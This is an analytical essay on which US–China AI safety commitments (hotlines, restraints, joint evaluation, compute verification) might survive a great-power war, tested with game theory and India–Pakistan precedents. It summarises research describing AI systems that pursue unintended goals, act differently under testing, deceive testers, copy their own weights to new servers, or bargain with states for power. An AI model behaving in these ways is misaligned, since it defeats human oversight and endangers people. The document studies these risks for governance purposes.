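# Which AI Safety Commitments Could Survive a Great-Power War

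## Misaligned AI, great-power war, and thin and deep commitments

International AI safety commitments cover how states build, test and use artificial intelligence, and when they warn one another about it. Some are signed agreements, and others are tacit norms of restraint that each side follows because it sees the other doing the same. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are also nuclear-armed rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between them would raise the chance of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Such a war would probably end most of their cooperation on AI safety, though perhaps not all of it.

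### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to go to that spot rather than to get the coin, and nobody could have told the difference by watching it during training. More capable systems are even harder to check because they can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

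Loss of control is the case where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, unlike the coin agent, which anyone can switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. "Cannot readily stop" is somewhere between the two in strictness, and it suits the subject of war because how readily people can stop a system depends partly on whether the governments whose computers it runs on are speaking to each other.

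Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. Uuk and colleagues note that a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through enough disruption alone, even if no AI gains control. A safety commitment can therefore help by making misaligned systems rarer or easier to contain.

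The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The rating covers only models available up to mid-2025. By August 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) could cite several real loss-of-control incidents, including one at OpenAI. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This evidence is inconclusive, but it is enough to make the risk worth reducing.

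### Misalignment risk and deliberate military use

Misalignment risk is the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause with AI, which would be common in wartime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) usefully treats loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in as four separate dangers.

If an army orders an AI system to cripple an enemy's power grid and the system does it, the system is obedient, however terrible the result. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a contrasting case, in which an advanced system ordered to defend networks interprets its orders broadly and attacks any system it judges potentially hostile. The damage could look identical from outside, even though nobody wanted this attack.

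Plain error is a further risk, distinct from misalignment. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026 Risk 4* (2025) warns that military AI could make false alarms in early-warning systems more likely. A false alarm might start a nuclear war even if no AI system pursued an unintended goal. So a commitment could be well worth keeping because it prevents accidental war, yet remove very little misalignment risk.

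### How war could raise misalignment risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions necessary for a severe loss of control: an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. War most directly affects deployment. It may also affect propensity, if developers skip the work that would have found or fixed a harmful one.

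Kempkey and colleagues offer the closest analysis of the link, but they wrote about civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a great-power war. They call this the most speculative part of their paper, report little direct historical or empirical evidence, and decline to quantify it. Some of their reasoning is stronger for a great-power war, because all of their mechanisms depend on the combatants obtaining highly capable AI, which the United States and China build themselves. Their argument that AI could replace human officials is weaker there, because it best fits a fragile state worn down by long fighting, and neither country would be in that condition in the first months of a war.

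**Safety checks compete with speed.** Testing takes time, and alignment work may reduce capability, so a government that fears defeat has a reason to cut back on both. Barnett and Scher argue that racing makes it harder to exercise caution, do alignment research or notice signs of danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, go further and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic device would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison slightly weakens their case, since the project assessed this risk despite being a wartime weapons programme. Kempkey and colleagues raise a better objection, that commanders may prefer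 slow and predictable systems because failure in battle is so damaging. Both sides rely on argument rather than empirical findings.

**AI gets more access to weapons and networks.** This has the best evidence, at least for the growth in access itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to identify targets, and Chinese military projects as cases where systems already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why the trend is hard to reverse: a force without such technology would be outmatched, so control passes to machines through a series of small decisions that each look sensible. The claim that wider access makes a misaligned system more dangerous is still an argument, but a fairly safe one, because a system that can read military communications and act without approval has more ways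 to do harm and to hide it. The danger shrinks if people can still override the system.

**War would increase secrecy.** *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, observes that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. That observation describes peacetime. In war, a laboratory that found its newest model deceiving its testers would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the enemy's laboratory might then make the same mistake. This effect on misalignment risk is an inference from the reluctance already familiar in arms control.

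**Each side suspects the other's warnings.** Suppose one government tells its enemy that a dangerous AI system has escaped and is spreading through certain servers, and that the enemy should disconnect them. The enemy should follow this advice if the warning is true, but a government that only wanted those servers switched off would send the same message. Shoker and colleagues point to a long record of misperception between states, including nuclear false alarms and civilian airliners shot down by mistake, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI-made deception to make crises harder to read. So there is good evidence that states misread one another under pressure, and it is reasonable to extrapolate that they would misread a warning about an AI system.

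**A misaligned system could benefit from states' failure to coordinate.** Two governments on speaking terms could shut down copies of an escaped system in both countries, but if they were at war, each might protect the copies on its own soil or never learn of the others. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's 2016 suggestion that an AI system could send its source code to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". The offer would work best on a government that was losing the war. This scenario rests almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers, but copying files under those conditions is very different from bargaining with a state.

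War could also lower misalignment risk by destroying the data centres used to train AI. Hendrycks and colleagues base a deterrence strategy on the threat that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects. On balance, war looks likely to raise misalignment risk if the AI industry survives and the war adds pressure, secrecy and military access. The effect is much less clear if the war destroys the industry.

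### Limited war and general war

The difference between those two kinds of war is large enough that every candidate commitment needs a separate rating for each.

A **limited war** is fighting between great powers that stays within a restricted area, has restricted aims, and leaves capitals, command systems and most data centres alone. A naval and air war around Taiwan could meet this definition, provided neither side struck the other's leadership or tried to destroy its AI industry. Thousands of people might die in such a war, but it would be limited because both governments would still function, most lines of communication would still work, and each side would still have something it hoped the other would spare.

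A **general war** is one in which fighting reaches the homelands, including communications and data centres, and nuclear weapons could be used. Cables and satellites may fail, and the officials responsible for answering messages may be dead or cut off. A government that expects to lose everything also has fewer reasons for restraint.

Real wars will not fit these categories neatly. Cyberattacks on a few data centres would not turn a regional war into a general one under these definitions, but a campaign against the whole industry would. A limited war can also become a general one within hours. A good rating for limited war therefore means only that a commitment would fare well for as long as the war stayed limited.

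### Thin and deep commitments

Commitments differ in how much they require of enemies. A **thin commitment** requires little contact, trust or disclosure, while a **deep commitment** requires continuing joint work or access. Many real arrangements fall between the two.

Shoker and colleagues list measures along most of the scale from thin to deep commitments, from crisis hotlines and shared incident reports to collaborative red teaming, in which testers attack a model together to find its weaknesses. Their Cold War precedents range just as widely, from rules for how rival navies behave at sea to on-site monitoring of technology. They also observe that research that makes a model safer is partly separate from research that makes it more powerful, so states could in principle share safety tests while keeping their best technical ideas to themselves. That would make some joint work a shallower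 commitment than it first appears.

The table places the candidates by what they demand. It implies nothing about whether they would work.

| Commitment | What it asks of each side | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint on releasing self-replicating AI systems (systems that can copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help) | To hold back; each side can do this alone | Thin |
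| Human control of nuclear weapons and major military decisions | To keep people in charge of its own forces | Thin |
| Hotline (a standing direct line between governments or militaries for use in a crisis) | To keep the line open and answer it | Thin |
| Emergency notification (a prompt warning that a dangerous accident has happened or may spread) | To admit that something has gone wrong, with enough detail to be useful | Thin to middle |
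| Shared research on AI safety | To exchange findings, and perhaps staff, over a long period | Middle to deep |
| Joint evaluation (testing of AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour by two or more states together) | To give the other side's experts some access to models or to test results | Deep |
| Compute verification (checking how another state uses its AI chips and data centres) | To accept monitoring of sensitive facilities | Deep |

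The two questions for each row are whether the commitment would last through the war and whether, if it did, it would make a catastrophe from misaligned AI less likely.

The commitments most likely to survive a war may not be the ones that do most to prevent misalignment. A commitment lasts when it stays easy and safe to keep with an enemy, which favours those that reveal little and require nobody to cross a border. Misalignment begins in training and shows up, if at all, in testing and use, mostly inside buildings that a hostile government would never open to outsiders. Commitments that cover the work in those buildings are more likely to change it, but also more likely to be the first that a war ends. A worse problem is that some commitments survive because they never required anyone to do anything differently, so their survival isn't evidence that they are worth having.

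A commitment's expected effect depends on both its chance of lasting and how much risk it removes if it lasts. Suppose one commitment has a 90 percent chance of lasting and would remove 1 percent of misalignment risk if it did, for an expected reduction of 0.9 percent. Another with a 10 percent chance of lasting that would remove 20 percent of the risk has an expected reduction of 2 percent, more than twice as much, although it will most likely collapse. Thin commitments also do not always have small effects, since a restraint that each side keeps by itself could directly target a dangerous behaviour. Inspections could do little to reduce the risk even if inspectors kept their access throughout a war, because they could be looking in the wrong place.

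## How to test whether a commitment would survive a war

No court or police force can make a government keep its promises to an enemy it is fighting. The political scientist James Morrow argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that the laws of war therefore work only if each side keeps them because it expects to do worse by breaking them. The same is true of AI safety commitments, so a test of whether one would last should look mainly at what each government could gain, lose and still do during the war, and much less at what it promised beforehand.

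### The six survival conditions

Six questions cover most of the ways a war could end a commitment.

1. **Does it work without the enemy's fresh cooperation?** A government can keep a ban on its own conduct without hearing from the enemy again. An inspection needs the enemy to issue visas, open doors and answer questions every time, and each request is a chance to refuse.
2. **How much military advantage does it forgo?** Giving up something useless is easy. Giving up a weapon that might win the war is very hard, and the pressure grows if the war goes badly. What counts is the advantage as the armed forces see it, which may differ from what an outside analyst would calculate.
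3. **Does it reveal targets or secrets?** An inspector who can describe a data centre well enough to verify its use can also describe it well enough to bomb it. A report of an AI accident may reveal which systems the military depends on and how they fail.
4. **Would the other side see a breach and know who was responsible?** Missiles have a visible point of launch. An AI system spreading through computer networks might have come from either enemy, a third country or a criminal group, and the first evidence might be weeks old.
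5. **Does keeping it look like weakness?** Governments at war worry about how the enemy, their allies and their own public will read any friendly gesture, and the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that this fear keeps many of them from talking at all. A restraint that nobody announces has much less of this problem.
6. **Would its equipment and staff survive attack?** A hotline needs cables or satellites, power, and a living person at each end with the authority to act on a message. A rule of conduct needs only a chain of command that still works.

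Some answers depend more than others on whether the war is limited or general. Equipment and staff would mostly be safe in a limited war and in serious danger in a general one. The need for secrecy would differ less, because even in a limited war each government has to consider what the enemy would do with a list of data centres if the fighting spread.

### Why the worst answer usually decides

Each of the six questions covers a separate way a commitment can fail, so five good answers can't make up for one very bad one. For example, a hotline that reveals no secrets and gives up no military advantage is still useless once someone cuts its cable.

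Suppose a commitment has a 95 percent chance of getting past each of five obstacles and a 10 percent chance of getting past a sixth. If the chances are independent, it has about an 8 percent chance of surviving. Raising the five high chances to 100 percent would increase that only to 10 percent, whereas raising the low one to 50 percent would increase it to about 39 percent. In a real war the chances would not be independent, since bombing that destroys equipment also makes governments less willing to cooperate, but anyone designing a commitment should still start with the obstacle it is least likely to get past.

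The main exception is the question of whether the other side would detect a breach. Detection matters because it allows retaliation, and the fear of retaliation deters breaches. If a breach would hurt the government that committed it, that government doesn't need to be deterred, so detection is unnecessary. Detection also won't deter a government that expects to be destroyed or has already lost whatever the enemy's restraint was protecting, because it no longer has a reason to fear retaliation.

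A commitment can survive a war even if it requires a large military sacrifice. A government may accept the sacrifice if it gains more from the enemy's matching one than it loses from its own, provided both sides expect the arrangement to last.

### Limits that enemies can find without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gave the classic account of how enemies can agree on limits without negotiating, which he called tacit bargaining. Each side watches what the other does and settles on a limit that both can expect the other to recognise. Schelling tested the underlying idea with informal puzzles. He asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they had arranged no place or time and could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and almost all picked noon. When he asked pairs to name the same side of a coin,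 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Heads was the better choice only because each person expected the other to choose it.

Schelling argued that limits in war tend to settle at conspicuous places, such as a river, a national border or the line between using a type of weapon and not using it at all. In the Korean War, American aircraft largely stayed south of the Yalu River, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, but they can't settle on "a little gas" that way because there is no obvious amount for both to choose.

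The wording of an AI commitment affects whether it has a natural stopping point. "No AI system may order a nuclear launch" has one, but "only moderate use of AI in targeting" doesn't mark where moderate use ends, so each side would suspect the other of stretching it. A cap on the computing power used to train a model is harder to classify, because a training run that exceeds it looks like any other from outside, even though a round number might be conspicuous on paper.

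Schelling's evidence that conspicuous limits are easier to keep is weaker than his logic. He acknowledged that his respondents were an unscientific sample. They also shared a culture and wanted to succeed together, while American and Chinese commanders would share less and would want to hurt each other. His examples from real wars are distorted by hindsight, because a limit that held looks conspicuous afterwards, and limits that both sides might have noticed but ignored are easy to forget. So conspicuousness probably makes a limit easier to keep, but it can't give a government a reason to keep it.

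### Why militaries kept some restraints and dropped others

The Second World War is a useful test because the same enemies tried to keep several restraints at once. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares limits on submarine attacks against civilian ships, aerial bombing of civilians, and chemical weapons. Germany abandoned its limits on submarine attacks within months. Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until 1940, and they never used gas against each other.

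The strength of the law doesn't explain this order. The submarine limits fell first, even though they were the clearest in law. Both countries had accepted a 1936 protocol that required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, while no treaty then in force set comparably specific rules for bombing.

Legro's explanation is the culture of each military service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's submarine arm expected to win by sinking merchant ships, so the limits conflicted with its main plan. Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland and pressed to do it. No major service on either side had organised itself around gas. In his account, restraint depends less on relations between the enemies than on what each military spent the previous twenty years preparing to do.

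The argument covers only one war and a few countries, and a historian who already knows the outcome can find a culture to match it. Culture is also hard to separate from military advantage, because a service that has trained for years with a weapon will use it more effectively. This overlap matters little for judging AI commitments, since under either explanation the test is whether some part of the armed forces has already built its war plan around the forbidden act. By that test, the prospects look poor for any limit on AI targeting, which both countries' militaries are developing, and better for a ban on something no commander has asked for.

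### Reciprocity, and who is able to break the rule

Morrow's work, which covers many more cases, treats a law of war as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no side can do better by changing only its own conduct. Such a pattern also needs a "common conjecture", a shared expectation that both sides will follow it. A law can therefore fail because one side openly rejects it, or because both accept it and then find that they gain by breaking it. A treaty mainly supports the shared expectation, by stating publicly what the rule is and who has accepted it.

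The theory covers both states and individual soldiers. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) uses three models, beginning with soldiers who meet enemy soldiers on the battlefield. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, lists three conditions for success: compliance between the warring states, compliance between their soldiers, and each military's control over its own people. Two presidents could both want to keep a restraint and still fail because a unit far from the capital did not comply.

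Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) compares his theory with the record of the twentieth century. It reports that reciprocity is stronger where both warring parties have ratified the relevant treaty, and that average compliance is lower on issues where individuals have more opportunity to commit violations. That fits the record he describes elsewhere, in which states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, generally failed to spare civilians, and treated prisoners well in some wars and badly in others. Almost any soldier who takes a prisoner can mistreat him, whereas using gas normally requires supplies and orders from above.

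Two findings in *Order within Anarchy* are discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. The first is that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, but ratification makes no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. China's signature would therefore be weak evidence about its conduct in a war, and its incentives would matter more. The second is that violations occur early in wars. The two sides couldn't count on a calm opening period in which to learn to trust a commitment's limits, so they would need to settle those limits and tell their own forces about them in peacetime.

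New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* calls the book the most comprehensive empirical study of when these laws work. But the study is observational, and governments choose which treaties to ratify. If they mostly ratify rules they would have kept anyway, compliance that appears to result from a treaty would actually result from their own interests. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* notes that studies of whether these laws change behaviour have reached conflicting results, and uses a survey experiment instead. The results give qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do so too. But the experiment tests only the role of public opinion, which would have little influence over a secret decision about an AI system.

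Some lawyers would object to relying so heavily on reciprocity, because important humanitarian rules bind a state whatever its enemy does. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that compliance depends on mutual expectations in practice, even where legal texts rule out reciprocity. That seems right for AI commitments, which have no comparable body of law or tradition behind them.

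Reputation could be another reason to comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute under which no signatory can physically halt another's AI work. He concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and adds that reputation is especially valuable if states continue to gain from trade. A war would end most trade between the enemies, so each would mainly have its reputation among allies and neutral countries to protect.

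### What happens to treaties in wartime

A nineteenth-century British court held that the first hostilities dissolved a treaty's obligations. The main statement of the modern law is *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, even between the states that are fighting. But the Commission avoided an outright presumption that treaties continue because it might have contradicted existing law, explains Lucius Caflisch, its special rapporteur on the subject, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*.

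Whether a treaty continues during a war depends first on its text. A clause about wartime settles the matter, as in a 1785 treaty between Prussia and the United States, which stated that war would not affect its humanitarian provisions. If ordinary interpretation of the text gives no answer, other factors count, including the treaty's subject, the number of parties, and the extent, intensity and length of the war. A limited war would thus threaten fewer treaties than a general one. The Commission also lists twelve categories of treaty whose subject suggests that they continue at least in part, such as those on the law of armed conflict, boundaries and the environment. Arms control does not have its own category. An AI agreement would have the best chance of surviving if it regulated wartime conduct and stated that it applied in war.

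Even then, a government that wanted to leave could probably find a way. Article 14 lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty so far as the treaty is incompatible with that defence, though not provisions designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. Both governments would surely claim self-defence. Another article bars an aggressor from dropping treaties when doing so would benefit it, but it relies chiefly on the Security Council to identify the aggressor, and the United States and China can each veto such a decision. The articles cover only written agreements, so they do not apply to tacit norms. They also have modest authority. The General Assembly took note of them in 2011, and as of July 2015 the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* listed no convention based on them.

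A treaty can remain legally in force during a war while nobody observes it. In 1948 the legal adviser of the US State Department wrote that non-political multilateral treaties had generally stayed in force through the Second World War, but that the war had ended or suspended their execution between opposing belligerents. An AI safety commitment reduces risk only while people act on it, so legal survival counts for little in the test.

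Treaty law can still help restore a commitment after it lapses. The Commission's articles allow a suspended treaty to resume when the war ends, and they confirm that enemies can make new agreements while still fighting, through a neutral country if necessary. A commitment that collapsed in the first week of a war could therefore return a few months later.

### A simple model of when restraint pays

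A repeated game, in which the same two players face the same choice again and again, shows how several of the survival conditions weigh against each other. Suppose two enemies are both keeping a restraint, and divide the war into periods of, say, a month. Four quantities matter:

- *b* is what mutual restraint is worth to a state in each period, compared with a situation in which both have abandoned it.
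- *g* is the extra gain from a breach in one period while the other side still holds back.
- *p* is the chance that the other side detects the breach and correctly attributes it.
- δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the future: how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. In a war it depends largely on the chance that the restraint will still matter next period.

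Assume that a side that detects a breach abandons the restraint for good. The breaching state then loses *b* in every later period. Counted from today, that loss is

b(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = bδ/(1 − δ).

It happens only with probability *p*, so the expected cost of a breach is pbδ/(1 − δ). Keeping the restraint is at least as good as breaking it if *g* is no larger than this cost. Dividing both sides by *b*, which must be positive, gives the condition

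**g/b ≤ δp/(1 − δ).**

The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period until caught, so the result doesn't depend on assuming a single breach.

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) can be read as the effective number of future periods, which is 9 when δ = 0.9 and 1.5 when δ = 0.6. The condition then compares the temptation, measured in periods' worth of restraint, with the chance of detection times that number.

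The values below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | δ | p | Largest g/b at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long future, breaches easy to see | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Long future, breaches hard to see | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Short future, breaches easy to see | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Short future, breaches hard to see | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Under the conditions in the first row, a state would resist a breach worth seven months of mutual restraint, while under those in the last it would give in to one worth half a month. War tends to push states towards the last row because it destroys the means of detection and makes the future uncertain. With these numbers, the shorter future weakens restraint more than the poorer detection does. Better monitoring would therefore help to sustain restraint in a long limited war, but would do little between governments that expected to be destroyed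 within days. If δ is 0.1, even perfect detection supports a ratio of only about 0.11.

If breaking a restraint would harm the side that breaks it, *g* is negative, and so is the left side of the condition. The right side can't fall below zero, even if detection is impossible and the government places no value on the future, so the restraint holds without monitoring, trust or any threat of retaliation. An example might be a restraint on releasing an AI system that would spread back into one's own networks. But the government making the decision has to believe that *g* is negative. A desperate leadership might wrongly believe it could aim such a system only at the enemy, and then the restraint would again depend on detection and on how much the leadership valued the future.

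### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is misperception. It leaves out retaliation for breaches that never happened, although states have often misread accidents as attacks. If *q* is the chance in each period that the restraint collapses over a false accusation, the threshold becomes δ(p − q)/(1 − δ(1 − q)). With δ = 0.9, p = 0.8 and a 10 percent chance of a false accusation, it drops from 7.2 to about 3.3. If *q* is as high as *p*, it drops to zero, because a state that is equally likely to be blamed either way gains nothing by holding back. This could matter a great deal for AI, because an AI accident would be unusually easy to mistake for an attack. Milder retaliation, such as suspending the restraint for a month, would make false accusations less damaging but would also deter less.

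The condition also has to hold for both sides, and the losing side will usually have a shorter time horizon and more temptation to break the commitment. A restraint that looks secure from Washington might therefore be close to collapse in Beijing, or the reverse.

Governments are also divided, but the model treats each as one person with one set of aims. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, a group of Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. Morrow recounts that they acted under a 1942 law intended to deter air raids, although the raids were over. The formula leaves out anger, revenge and officers who act on their own. With AI, engineers at a private company might be able to break a restraint, as well as soldiers.

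The condition shows only that restraint could last. Two states might satisfy it and still fight without limits, because each must also expect the other to hold back. Schelling's conspicuous limits and Morrow's public treaties help create that expectation. The formula also assumes that the commitment can physically operate, but a hotline may be down even when a government has every reason to answer it.

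## Checking the test against India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are a good check on the six survival conditions because they have fought several wars since independence in 1947, both now have nuclear weapons, and they have kept some of their agreements through the fighting. Five arrangements matter here: a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, a ban on attacking nuclear sites, a telephone line between the heads of military operations, and two agreements on giving notice of missile tests and nuclear-weapon accidents. Only the river treaty existed during the wars of 1965 and 1971. The ban and the telephone line were in place by the 1999 Kargil war in Kashmir. The notification agreements followed in 2005 and 2007, and their first serious trial was the four-day conflict of May 2025.

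### The ban on attacking nuclear sites

The two foreign secretaries signed the ban on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the text, which has only three articles. Each country must refrain from any action aimed at damaging or destroying the other's nuclear installations. On 1 January each year, it must also give the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations.

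By this test, the ban should last, because each side can keep it alone and bombing a reactor would bring fallout and reprisals for little military gain. The lists look more fragile, since a list of coordinates could also serve as a list of targets. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, explains how the two governments limited that danger. The 1999 lists, the only public ones, give degrees and minutes but no seconds, and the stated point may itself be some way from the site. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere in a circle three to six kilometres in radius, and the larger circle covers about 113 square kilometres. Each government also decides which sites to list. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, which would have needed more cooperation than any other part of the agreement. India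 feared the clause would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave it up.

Mehmood found no confirmed attack on a nuclear site through the Kargil war and the 2019 air clashes, and added that outsiders cannot check what the secret war plans contain. In May 2025, rumours spread that India had struck a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani facility.

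India and Pakistan have also kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations. They did so on 1 January 2026 for the 35th year running, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) describes relations at the time as still in deep freeze, and notes that the two sides exchanged lists of prisoners as well. But the exchange takes place on one day a year, and no war since 1992 has included that day, so officials have never handed over the lists during fighting. They came closest in January 2002, when both armies had mobilised.

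It is harder to tell whether the agreement causes the restraint. Mehmood reports that the analyst Toby Dalton considers it largely symbolic, because deterrence now protects the sites and satellites can find them anyway. Events before 1988 give this some support. Between 1982 and 1985 Pakistan feared an Indian raid on its uranium enrichment plant, but none came, even though no agreement then forbade one. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist had warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such a raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Mehmood replies that the agreement has let both militaries spend less on guarding the sites and obliges commanders to ask political leaders before attacking one. Both claims are plausible, but he mostly infers them. The agreement also did not always reassure Pakistan. In May 1998, just before its own nuclear tests, Pakistan thought an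 attack on its nuclear sites was imminent and formally warned India, which answered that it stood by the agreement.

India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend the ban to cities and economic targets. Pakistan declined both times. Its conventional forces are much weaker than India's, and its strategy depends partly on being able to threaten such targets. This matches Legro's finding that limits in the Second World War tended to fail when they conflicted with a military's main plan.

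### Hotlines and notifications

The Indian and Pakistani armies each have a director-general of military operations, who runs day-to-day operations. By most accounts the telephone line between the two officers dates from just after the 1971 war, and Mehmood records that the governments agreed to re-establish it in 1990. Under the test, the line is likely to survive a limited war, because using it reveals few secrets and both headquarters will probably keep working. In July 1999 the two officers met at the Attari border crossing to arrange the Pakistani withdrawal that ended the Kargil war.

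The line had a mixed record in May 2025. India's director-general said afterwards that he had tried to explain the first strikes to his counterpart, who rebuffed him. Three days later the Pakistani officer called, and the two agreed to stop firing at five o'clock that afternoon, Indian time. The call may not have brought about the ceasefire. In the *Transcript of the Weekly Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2025) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the spokesperson credits American intervention, while India maintains that the two militaries settled it directly. On either account, the line was most useful once both governments wanted to stop.

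The missile-test agreement requires more routine contact. Under the 2005 text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, each country must give at least three days' notice before the five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The countries send this notice through their foreign offices and embassies, and it discloses little beyond what airspace warnings would. Both have mostly complied, though there have been complaints. Yousaf (2024), in *Pakistan accuses India of violating accord with Agni-5 test*, reports that Pakistan complained that India gave notice of a long-range missile test but missed the three-day deadline.

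Pakistan tested a ballistic missile, the Abdali, on 3 May 2025, four days before the fighting began. The Financial Express' *Pakistan tests 450km-range Abdali ballistic missile* says that Indian officials had condemned the planned launch hours earlier. They could have learned of it from a formal notice or from the public warnings to aircraft and ships that the agreement also requires, so it is unclear whether Pakistan kept the agreement during the crisis.

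The nuclear-accident agreement of 2007 is the closest of the five to a warning about an AI accident. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accident relating to nuclear weapons if it could spread radioactive fallout across the border or risk starting a nuclear war, and it names two hotlines for the purpose. No such accident is publicly known, so the requirement has apparently never been used. The agreement runs for five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) announced an extension to 2022. Neither government seems to have publicised a later one, and it is uncertain whether the agreement was in force in May 2025.

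On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crossed the border and crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. The two countries were at peace and had hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their militaries. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), India's foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart that day. Reports at the time indicated that the military hotline went unused too. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it.

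The accident fell outside both notification agreements. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the 2007 one covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, which this missile was not carrying. The Stimson Center memo argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the 2005 agreement had included cruise missiles. That seems doubtful, because the agreement requires three days' notice, and India attributed the launch to a malfunction during routine maintenance, which nobody could have announced in advance. India could also have called Pakistan without a treaty requiring it to. The hotline agreements were still in place and the equipment probably worked, but India did not use the hotlines. None of the six survival conditions would have given a strong reason to expect this, since the line was intact, calling would have given up no military advantage, and there was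 no war to make a call look weak. Embarrassment, confusion about what had happened, or officials waiting for permission could each explain the silence.

### Why the Indus Waters Treaty lasted, and why India suspended it

The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960. The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers and reserves most of the water in the three western rivers for Pakistan. India is upstream and may use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for hydroelectric plants that store little water. The treaty is a much deeper commitment than a hotline. Each country appoints a commissioner, and the two commissioners exchange river data, inspect each other's works and are supposed to meet at least once a year. If they can't settle a dispute, it can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

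The treaty outlasted the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, although a war should have ended that kind of joint work quickly. India kept paying towards Pakistan's new canals during the 1965 war. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced the next day that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance". The treaty had already broken down when the fourth war began two weeks later.

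Most of the survival conditions can't explain both facts, because whether the treaty met them changed little between 1999 and 2025. The treaty's joint work always needed fresh cooperation. River data always revealed few military secrets, and Pakistan could always tell when the water stopped. Cutting the flow would have had little effect on a war lasting days or weeks, and India still lacked the reservoirs to hold back the western rivers for long.

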